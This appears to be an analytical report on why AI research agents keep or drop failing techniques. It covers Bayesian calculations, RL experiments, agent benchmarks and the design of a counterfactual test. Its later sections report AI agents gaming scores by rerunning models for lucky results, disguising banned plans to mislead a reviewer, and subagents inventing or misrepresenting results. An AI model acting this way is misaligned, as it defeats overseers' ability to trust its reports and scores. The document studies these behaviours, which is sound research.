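The models play a short text game. Obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit of a room, and each has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer. The player earns a reward by clearing the obstacles and leaving within a step limit. Each obstacle has a default tool, which represents the known technique. In the normal world, the default works 80% of the time and the other tool does nothing. In the changed world, the default never works and the other tool always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key fails can't tell from the message whether the key jammed or the lock has changed.

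Let ν be the probability that an obstacle has changed. After k failures of the default tool, the probability of a change is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k)

The term 0.2^k is the chance of k unlucky failures in a row in the normal world. In the changed world, failure is certain. If ν is 10%, the steps are:

| Failures | Changed | Not changed, but unlucky | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
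| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 / 0.28 = 36% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 | 0.1 / 0.136 = 74% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0072 | 0.1 / 0.1072 = 93% |

On the last attempt, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or 44%. After one failure, the key still has a 51% chance of succeeding, compared with 36% for the hammer. After two failures, the hammer is much more likely to succeed.

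The threshold is lower when the player has attempts to spare. With two left, using each tool once beats using the key twice whenever π is above about 14%. Similarly, a research agent with a budget for many runs can reasonably test a network without batch normalization before it believes that batch normalization fails.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models (10.7 million parameters) on 9 million games played by a scripted player, which tried the default first and, after k failures, switched with probability π(k). They then trained the models with reinforcement learning. They measured how the models divided their probability between the two tools after each failure.

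| Rule changes | Failures | Probability of a change | Share on the hammer before RL | Share on the hammer after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of the time | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of the time | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as the player they had learned from. Reinforcement learning made them less likely to give up a reliable rule after one failure and more likely to give it up after two, and both changes were improvements. Since the key works in most games, rewards might have been expected to make the models persist with it longer.

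Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch from the key to the hammer only if they already switched in time on some attempts. In another set of corpora, the researchers replaced most of the games with games by a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When a timely switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reinforcement learning reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

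The reason is that the algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. A group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore calculated, before training, how many such groups a run should expect:

D = Σ r · (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The sum runs over the problems, q is the chance that a single attempt switches and wins, N is the number of attempts in a group, and r is how often the run repeats the problem. They fitted the chance that a run learns to switch to the outcomes of 400 runs:

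P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D))

With 10 expected successful groups, a run has about a 10% chance of learning to switch. The chance rises to about 50% with 35 and about 90% with 80. The law explains why large groups did badly. With 102,400 attempts, groups of 256 cover only 400 problems. If 5% of obstacles change, a run can learn the switch from only about 20 of those problems, and 20 successful groups give only a 25% chance. One of ten such runs learned it, compared with nine of ten when the groups had four attempts. None of the 90 runs had learned the rare switch, but with four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the fitted law gives 15.1.

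The threshold of 35 applies to this game and training recipe. The mechanism could affect research agents if their training rarely rewards them for dropping a well-known technique, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not test that.

### Well-practised rules did not resist more

Each rule appeared in 90,000, 9,000 or 900 games, independently of its reliability. The models' behaviour changed least with each failure for the rules they had seen in only 900 games, so seeing a rule more often did not make it harder to dislodge. For well-practised rules, the models learned how often each rule changed and responded accordingly.

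This agrees with the formula, which contains the probability of a change but not the number of games. Similarly, a reasonable prior for a known technique such as batch normalization depends on how often it fails on tasks like the present one, not on how many papers mention it.

A test of OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, suggests the opposite. After one failure, its final version switched 95% of the time for rules with a weak prior and 74% of the time for rules with a strong one. Part of this difference existed before any failure, and ordinary pretraining does not separate how often a model has seen a rule from how reliable the rule is. If the next attempt is the last, switching after one failure is better than persisting only when the chance of a change is above about 14%, so the model may have given up too quickly even on rules with a strong prior.

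### A tool that breaks without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) put larger models in a similar situation. The design follows the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which an examiner changes the sorting rule without telling the person being tested. Ye's agents scheduled meetings using three interchangeable groups of tools, A, B and C, and only one group worked at a time. The names did not indicate which group to use, so any preference had to form during the session, as it did in Luchins's practice problems.

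Tool group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied each session into three versions. A worked again in the first, C worked for the first time in the second, and B kept working in the third, the null variant. Failed tools returned a bare failure message. The table shows how often agents called no working tool during the 25 turns after the copy, over 16 sessions per model.

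| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |

Every model missed the working tools most often when those tools had never worked before, but the misses had different causes. DeepSeek had settled on group B in 12 of 16 sessions, and whenever it missed C in those sessions, it went back to B, which is persistence. MiMo had settled on B in only two sessions, so most of its misses came from never having learned which group worked. GPT-5.5 often called all three groups at once, which completed 87% of the turns after the change to C but used many unnecessary calls.

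In Ye's test, a working tool never fails, so the agents had little reason to keep trying one that did. Suppose an agent starts with no view of how often a working tool fails, then sees 25 successes in a row. It should expect a working tool to fail about once in 27 calls. If it puts the chance of a change at 1%, one failure raises that to 21%, two to 79% and three to 97%. In one session, DeepSeek kept calling group A's tools for all 25 turns after the change to C. At one point it noted "All failed" and took meeting times from a different kind of tool instead.

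Clearer error messages did not help. Ye told agents that a failed tool was temporarily unavailable and measured how consistently they used the group of tools that worked after every change. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.06 with the bare message and 0.05 with the clearer one, and DeepSeek scored 0.36 and 0.34. The clearer message was tested in only four or five sessions per model. An explicit instruction to reuse whatever had just worked and switch groups after any failure helped the stronger models. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo and Gemini barely improved.

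That instruction suits tools that fail only when they are broken. In the text game, with a rule that changes 5% of the time, a player who followed it would switch after one failure, and the chance of winning on the last attempt would fall from 63% to 21%.

An agent can also repeat a failed action for reasons unrelated to its prior. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that recording a failed call in the transcript raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, whether the message after it reported failure or success. Research agents use much larger models, but a log full of code that uses batch normalization could similarly make them more likely to use it again.

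### Unreliable techniques justify more patience

The formula for the text game also shows how long it is reasonable to persist at different noise levels. The table gives the number of consecutive failures needed before a change is at least 90% probable.

| How often the default normally works | Chance of a change is 10% | Chance of a change is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 |
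| 20% | 20 | 31 |

Animals and people also keep repeating an action for longer after rewards stop if it was rewarded only sometimes. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s, and *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes it as the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* discusses one explanation, that occasional rewards make it harder to notice when rewards have stopped.

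But a long record of success doesn't always justify more patience. Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, modelled an ideal learner whose efforts succeed 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones. The learner also has to infer how often conditions change. After 20 successes, a few failures made it stop trying for a long time, because it had inferred that changes were rare and so expected the bad conditions to last. After only five successes, the same failures made it stop for less time.

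### The same calculation for a training experiment

Training runs return scores that vary, so the calculation needs a different form. Suppose an agent expects a known technique to add 2 points of accuracy on a task, with a standard deviation of 1 point. It therefore starts out 97.7% sure that the technique helps. Repeated runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The agent trains the network with and without the technique, and each such pair shows a loss of 1 point. The probability that the technique truly helps follows in four steps:

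1. Both runs in a pair vary, so the variance of their difference is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.
2. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how much weight each source of information gets. The prior has precision 1 and each pair has precision 1/0.5 = 2, so after n pairs the total is 1 + 2n.
3. The new estimate of the gain is the weighted average of the expected 2 points and the observed −1, which is (2 − 2n)/(1 + 2n). Its standard deviation is 1/√(1 + 2n).
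4. The probability that the technique helps is the part of this bell curve above zero.

| Pairs | Estimated gain | Standard deviation | Probability that the technique helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 19% |
| 3 | −0.57 | 0.38 | 6.5% |

After one pair, the agent has as much reason to keep the technique as to drop it. After three pairs, keeping it is hard to defend without other evidence for it.

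The calculation averages all the pairs, so an agent can't get the answer it wants by rerunning the experiment until one pair shows a gain. If the technique actually lowers the score by 1 point, about 8% of pairs will still show a gain, so an agent that keeps repeating the comparison has a one in three chance of seeing at least one gain within five pairs.

How long it is reasonable to persist depends heavily on how much results vary between runs. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ImageNet, but all the runs started from the same pretrained network, which leaves out some of the variation. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of data causes more variation than the network's random starting weights, and that the average published improvement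 is only about twice the standard deviation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that would be a gain of 1 point, so the 2 points assumed above describe a technique with an unusually strong record.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these probabilities that the technique helps:

| Assumption | After 1 pair | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 19% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
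| Runs vary by 1 point | 89% | 76% | 62% | 50% |
| Runs vary by 0.1 points | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Expected gain is 1 point | 28% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Expected gain varies by 0.5 points between tasks | 99% | 92% | 74% | 50% |

Whether it is reasonable for an agent to keep the technique after three bad pairs depends on the noise and on how consistently the technique has worked before. The agent's prior should reflect the technique's actual record on comparable tasks, because a prior stronger than that record supports could justify any amount of persistence.

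### Stating the limit in advance

Before running any agent, a tester has to specify after how many unfavorable comparisons it becomes a mistake to keep the technique. Setting that number requires measuring the noise and how much the technique hurts performance, and choosing the strongest prior that the technique's record could support. Without those figures, the tester can't tell whether an agent is being stubborn or patient. The same problem arises when agents persist with weak ideas in long research runs.

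If the tester accepts the strong prior in the last row of the table, the agent needs eight pairs to bring the probability that the technique helps below 5% when the loss is 1 point. When the loss is 3 points, three pairs bring that probability below 0.1%. Making the technique fail by a wider margin therefore uses far fewer resources than giving the agent a larger budget.

A much larger loss, such as the ten points expected in the batch normalization variant with two images per pass, could also come from a bug in the agent's code. The calculation doesn't account for that possibility, so it would be sensible to check the code or repeat the run once.

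Tests of statistical significance set a different limit. Du (*When +1% Is Not Enough*, 2025) recommends training both versions with the same random seeds, so that shared randomness cancels out and the difference is less noisy. Du's test calculates how often an average difference as large as the observed one would appear if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With three pairs there are only eight combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. Even if every pair shows a loss, the test needs six pairs to get below 0.05. That is a reasonable standard for a published claim, but it is too strict for judging an agent that only has to decide which network to submit, because it would excuse the agent for ignoring three bad results in a row.

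The tester also needs to define what counts as giving up too early. In the null variant with 16 images per pass, batch normalization leads by only half a point on average, so if runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it will lose about 24% of single paired comparisons. An agent that drops the layer after one loss may just have been unlucky.

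## Persistence with weak ideas in full research runs

In ordinary research runs, nobody works out in advance how long an agent may reasonably keep a failing idea, so researchers have to read the logs afterwards and judge how the agent reacted to bad results. Several groups did this in 2026, on tasks ranging from chemistry to training language models. None of them altered a task to make a known technique fail, so their results show how agents in general handle evidence against their ideas. A strong prior is only one possible explanation for the results.

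### Coding how agents use evidence

The chemistry agent that kept a structure its measurements contradicted comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a study of more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In four domains, the agents mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or training a model to predict the properties of materials. In three, they had to work out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, fell between these two types. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are programs that format a model's prompts, run its tool calls and return the results.

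Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of the logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments or final answers, and linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the linked steps for patterns. It recorded ignored evidence when no later step used a result the agent had collected, and a fixed belief when no hypothesis in the log replaced an earlier one. Agents ignored some evidence in 68% of logs and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. They revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26%.

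| Share of logs in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

These figures count logs, so an agent that uses 29 of its 30 results is still counted as having ignored evidence. An agent whose first hypothesis was correct also had no reason to revise it. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82%), perhaps because much of the output there, such as a list of files, needs no response. The last row of the table is the closest measure of persistence, and its rates are much lower than the headline figures.

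The coding may also overstate how much evidence the agents ignored. Claude read 20 messages at a time, so it probably missed links between distant messages, and it had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of. Experts who checked 25 logs agreed with 95.7% of its labels and links, but they seem to have judged the links it drew, and evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing. The paper's figures also conflict. In one appendix passage, the rate of ignored evidence is 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and the rate of revision after contrary evidence is only 4% and 1%, respectively.

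The researchers conclude that the base model matters far more than the scaffold. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. However, the two scaffolds differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls, so we can learn little from the comparison about scaffolds that help an agent keep track of evidence. The running record of hypotheses that Yu and colleagues gave their agents did make failures to revise less common. The 1.5% also concerns success rather than revision, and the researchers coded logs from only one of the two scaffolds.

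In another experiment, agents began with almost all the steps of an earlier failed attempt in their history. Success fell to 12% or less when they identified molecules or ions, but stayed at 40% or more when they predicted the properties of materials. The researchers conclude that faulty reasoning anchors the agent. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. The program repeated the earlier tool calls, which in the ion task would have used up some of the limited sample.

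### Dropping ideas early and keeping the project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied much longer runs. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and each submission's authors graded the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues call this method shadow evaluation. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold, with six days, $3,000 for model calls and a budget for GPUs. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the kind of data given to a tabular prediction model has changed.

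The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents gave up on these ideas quickly, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours.

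Dropping an idea after one weak test puts too much weight on the result. Suppose an agent thinks an approach has an even chance of being useful, and its small test would detect a useful approach only 30% of the time. After a failed test, the chance that the approach is useful is still 0.35/0.85, or 41%. Moving on may still be sensible if the agent has something better to try, but the agent has not shown that the approach fails.

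Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after this. The detector agent, with more than 100 hours left, argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about its negative results. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents' AI reviewer, which could see only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They persisted with the project as a whole, although they had dropped its individual hypotheses too easily.

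The agents did respond to some results. The persona agent tested a rival method with the same training budget and accepted the result when it overturned the paper's main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent hid or misrepresented an experiment to support a better story. A tester who looked only at whether the agents revised their claims would rate them well.

Two runs are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could affect how they read the logs. They repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent also ran weak experiments and reported a negative finding. It did find real data that had changed in character, whereas the first agent had used mostly synthetic changes.

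### Noise that looks like progress

An agent may also keep a weak idea because it believes the idea worked. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 119 existing runs from three benchmarks. For two of the benchmarks, the logs contain the measured result of each experiment, so the agent's conclusions can be checked. One is a speedrun, in which agents try to train a small language model faster than the current record, and the other is Chip-Bench, in which they optimize hardware designs.

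| Share of experiments that | Agent saw an improvement | Agent saw none | Agent gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the run's best so far, speedrun | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| Beat the run's best so far, Chip-Bench | 29% | 20% | 31% |
| Had a later experiment built on them, speedrun | 91% | 20% | 33% |
| Had a later experiment built on them, Chip-Bench | 52% | 60% | 51% |

On the speedrun, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed were real, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a claimed gain that was not real. Rerunning the same configuration there changes the result more than most configuration changes do. An improvement counted as real only if it beat the run's best result, not just the starting configuration. The agents' judgments were still somewhat informative on the speedrun, where a claimed improvement was 16 times as likely to be real as a result they rejected.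 On Chip-Bench, experiments that the agents called improvements beat the run's best no more often than those they did not comment on.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one change in 20 truly helps and always looks better when tested, while each useless change looks better half the time because of noise. The share of apparent improvements that are real is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 9.5%

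The share rises to 17% if the agent requires two independent wins, and to 63% if it requires five. An agent that builds on an idea after only one win will therefore build mostly on noise, even if it believes all its results and has no favourite technique.

These agents failed to recognize adverse results rather than rejecting them. In a counterfactual variant, an agent that keeps batch normalization may likewise have seen one lucky run, which a grader who looks only at the final code would mistake for a refusal to give up the layer.

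Shi and colleagues also measured what agents did after a result that the agents themselves judged bad. The four models with enough such cases moved to a different subject in their next experiment between 40% and 52% of the time. Shi and colleagues treat switching or staying as a matter of style and call neither correct. On Chip-Bench, the fourth and later tries of an idea won about as often as the first three (33% against 28%). These later tries made up 36% of experiments but contributed only 10% of the real gain. On nine of ten tasks, the best run also tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. Both findings suggest that long persistence rarely helps much on these tasks, but they are correlations, and better agents may have more ideas worth testing.

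### When the established technique works

Reusing established techniques can also work very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour out of other language models. One was sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared their results and could train each method for about half an hour on one GPU.

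The agents proposed 1,601 methods and settled mostly on one type for each behaviour. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly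 150 noisy scores.

The agents may have converged because of feedback as well as recall. Each run began with a literature survey that showed them the established methods, and they could see which methods scored well. On sycophancy, their usual approach also did much better than an obvious alternative, plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. When Chen and colleagues restricted one run to supervised fine-tuning, its best method closed only 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted run.

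On two other behaviours, the agents began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better. This is evidence that they responded to results, but both methods are well known, so the agents didn't have to accept that the whole familiar approach had failed.

The agents may also have missed better methods by choosing familiar ones. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for two behaviours and approved only methods that another model rated as surprising. For power seeking, the winning method matched the earlier one on the benchmarks and did much better in a separate audit, in which another model tested the resulting model in conversation. For sycophancy, the winning method scored higher on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit. The agents' usual choice for power seeking was good but probably not the best available.

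Starting the agents from different ideas did not keep the search varied. Chen and colleagues had five agents work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, and gave each agent a different human idea. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, the methods were about as concentrated as if 92% belonged to one family and 8% to another, and the final scores were no better than without human ideas.

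### Causes of persistence

An agent that keeps a failing technique may have a strong prior, but at least five other causes can produce the same final code. The log can often separate them:

| Cause | Log evidence for it | Log evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | The agent reads the bad result correctly and keeps the technique, but drops less familiar ideas on similar evidence | It is equally slow to drop unfamiliar ideas |
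| Noise read as success | It claims a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs | It repeated the comparison and saw a clear loss |
| Suspected bug | It inspects or changes the code after the bad result, then reruns the experiment | It mentions a possible bug but never looks for one |
| Small budget | Little time or money remained when the bad result arrived | It finished with much of the budget unspent |
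| Lost context | The bad result disappears from its working history before the technique returns | It mentions the result again and still keeps the technique |
| Instructions | The task requires the method or a particular kind of output | The instructions leave the choice open |

Both of Kirgis and colleagues' main runs ended with less than half of the model-call budget spent, so lack of money does not explain why the agents did not start again. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, however, used the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left after it began to scale up a candidate. Judging by a log of that run, the agent had a better excuse for weak final experiments, although it had managed the budget badly.

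Lost context is also unlikely to be the main cause. A software fault reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's five times, but both agents failed in similar ways. Two runs on different questions are not enough to rule out lost context, however. Both agents also acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them, so they did lose track of some things they had been told.

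The instructions probably had some effect on the detector run. The agent had to deliver a paper and could not abstain, so an agent that found nothing had good reason to write up a negative result. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the instructions asked for persistence. They described the human idea as "your anchor and where the search keeps returning", although they let the agent abandon it after a fair try. An agent that kept returning to a weak idea in that experiment might just have been following them.

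Suspected bugs are harder to interpret because sometimes there really is a bug. In the detector run, a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, and the agent checked its statistics and found an error. In one of the molecular simulations in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, GPT-4o missed a real bug. It had given the program a directory instead of a file, but it blamed the heating rate and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors. A tester can compare how often an agent checks its code after results that favour the technique and after results that don't. Some imbalance is reasonable, since surprising results are more often wrong, but an agent that checks only unwelcome results will tend to confirm what it already believed.

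An agent may also keep an idea because it can't think of a better one. Kirgis and colleagues could not agree on whether their agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had become stuck on their early conclusions. The log can help distinguish these explanations if it contains an untested alternative that the agent had proposed, as with the two methods that the persona agent planned to test and then abandoned. The agents could have asked a subagent, a separate copy of the model without the history of failed attempts, to start over, but they rarely did.

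### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Much of the evidence in the table is text the agent wrote, which may not reflect why it made its choice. Shi and colleagues deal with this by letting an agent's text propose a hypothesis but counting only the results of actions it carried out as evidence for or against that hypothesis. The same rule works for excuses. If an agent writes that a bug probably caused the bad result and then searches for the bug, its action supports the explanation. If it writes that it has no time to test an alternative but has 60% of its budget left, the excuse is inconsistent with the log.

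Chen and colleagues used a monitor that read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and confirmed cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Careful researchers also repeat runs to measure noise, so without that sentence the same actions might have looked like good practice. Many speedrun agents misread noise, but this agent understood it and used it to raise its score.

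Text written for a reader is less reliable than working notes. In eight of the 39 cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan, and their reasoning revealed this. Summaries can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught these because it had instructions to check the subagents' work. An agent that later cites such a summary may believe that its technique worked when the experiment had failed, so a tester should compare each claim with the program's original output.

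Missing reasoning is harder to deal with. Some models' logs contain little reasoning, and Shi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models did not reason or did not write their reasoning down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 out of 1 on a measure of whether experiments answer questions the agent has written down, compared with 0.42 to 0.51 for the GPT models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Shi and colleagues attribute low scores of this kind to missing text. A study that counted how often agents admit a technique has failed would therefore partly measure how much they write. If the log contains only the bad result and the unchanged code, the tester knows the agent kept the technique but cannot tell why.

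## Building a valid test: controls, checks and scoring

A reader often can't tell from the log of an ordinary run why an agent kept a weak idea, because nobody controlled what the agent expected or what its experiments would find. A task designer can control both. The procedure below combines checks that researchers have used separately, mostly outside machine learning.

1. Build versions of the task in which a familiar and an unfamiliar technique each work and fail, plus a null variant.
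2. Ask the model, before any run, how much it expects the technique to gain in each version.
3. Run a reference check on every version.
4. Write down what counts as dropping the technique and how many runs each version will get.
5. Run the agent equally often on every version, each time in a fresh workspace.
6. Compute the adaptation score, then read the logs to explain it.

### Four cells and a null variant

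Crossing the two factors gives four cells:

| | The technique works | The technique fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar technique | Original task, such as batch normalization with 32 images per pass | Counterfactual variant, such as batch normalization with two images per pass |
| Unfamiliar technique | A layer the agent does not know, which helps | The same layer in a task where it hurts |

Testing the agent on the original task checks that it can do the work at all and that it uses the technique when it should. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 language models solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on altered versions. Without the scores on familiar puzzles, the low scores on altered ones could have meant that the models were bad at puzzles.

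An agent that keeps batch normalization in the counterfactual variant may have a strong prior in its favor, or it may be slow to drop any technique. The control in which an unfamiliar layer fails distinguishes these explanations. If the agent drops the unfamiliar layer in most runs but keeps batch normalization in most runs, it can evidently recognize a failure, which points to a strong prior.

Including an unfamiliar technique that works catches an agent that discards whatever it doesn't recognize. Such an agent would drop the unknown layer whether the layer worked or failed, so if the designer ran only the failing case, the agent would appear to be responding to the evidence.

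A null variant, such as the memory limit of 16 images, shows how often the agent drops the technique only because the task looks unusual.

The simplest way to make a technique unfamiliar is to supply the same layer under a neutral name, in a compiled module whose code the agent can't read. The layer then has the same effect on accuracy in both rows of the table. But the agent can pass a few numbers through the module, see that they come out with mean 0 and variance 1, and recognize batch normalization. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes, the models still recognized the study behind one of the ten questions. An agent may also reasonably distrust a module it can't inspect. The alternative is to invent a layer with readable code. This is more natural, but the designer then has to match its gains and losses in accuracy to those of the famous layer.

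### Recording what the agent expects

The results of a variant conflict with the agent's prior only if the agent expected the technique to help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, provide a way to find out. They gave a language model a description of a training setup and a proposed change, and asked for the median gain that the change would produce:

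ĝ = M(E, a, H) ≈ median of g when a is run in E

Here E is the setup (the starting model, data, budget and evaluation), a is the change, H is a list of past experiments with their results, and g is the measured gain. When H is empty, the prediction ĝ comes only from the model's prior and the description.

Wang and colleagues compared such predictions with real experiments, using a collection of 2,653 records. They scored the agreement between predicted and measured rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With no records, Claude Opus 5 scored between 0.43 and 0.62 in five setups. In one of these setups, the scores of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. Because models differ so much, the designer has to question the same model that will run the task.

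In one case, the proposed change was a variant of Muon, a popular optimizer, for Nanochat, a small language model whose starting recipe already used Muon. A program that predicts from the results of similar changes in other setups predicted that the variant would improve Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. Opus 5, without any records of past results, predicted that it would worsen Nanochat by 0.035, and the measured decline was 0.036. A model can therefore predict that a popular kind of change will fail in a particular setting.

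The designer should ask for the prediction in separate sessions, since the question might prompt an agent to test the technique. In each session, the agent gets the task description and starting code but can't run anything. Wang and colleagues asked only for a median. The designer also needs the probability that the gain is negative, because an agent that expects 2 points give or take 1 needs more evidence to change its mind than one that expects 2 points give or take 3. Predictions for the unfamiliar technique should be close to zero or widely scattered. If they aren't, the agent has probably recognized the technique.

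Repeating the question after a run, with the run's results as H, helps explain why an agent kept a failing technique. If the agent now predicts a loss but submitted the technique anyway, it read the results and did not act on them. If it still predicts a gain, the results did not change its forecast. Stated forecasts do respond to results, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, where records from the same setup raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. But a stated forecast may differ from whatever drives the agent's choices, so it is only supporting evidence.

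### The reference check

With ordinary scripts and no agent, the designer confirms three things about the variant.

The technique has to fail across random seeds and settings, so the designer trains the network with and without it at several learning rates and training lengths, then compares the best-tuned version of each. If the technique fails only at the default learning rate, an agent that tunes the rate is right to keep it.

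A substitute has to work, as group normalization should in the batch normalization variants.

The budget has to be large enough for the agent to find out whether the technique helps. The designer can test this with a script that makes the obvious comparison within that budget. Suppose the technique gains 0.5 points over the best alternative in the original and loses 1 point in the variant, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A script that trains three networks with each option and keeps the option with the higher average will drop the technique in 99% of variant runs, but also in 11% of original runs. The difference, 0.88, is a fairer standard for an agent than 1. The script has an advantage because the designer has already chosen its comparison, much as the optimizer in Chauhan's identifiability check receives both candidate laws.

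A variant can pass these checks and still allow more than one defensible answer. Two of the 18 questions Zhang and Li kept turned out to have a second valid analysis. In one, several data columns recorded disease activity. Agents followed reversed evidence in 61% of runs on the full set, and in 65% when those two questions were excluded. A designer can look for such problems by asking a colleague to argue for keeping the technique, and can report results with and without any doubtful variant.

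Changing a problem can also make its instructions ambiguous. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes altered puzzles that had several plausible answers until the researchers added instructions, such as asking for the simplest valid solution. In the shoe task, the instructions must state whether average or worst-class accuracy decides the result. The designer should add any such clarification to every version, so that its presence doesn't reveal which one is the variant.

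### The adaptation score

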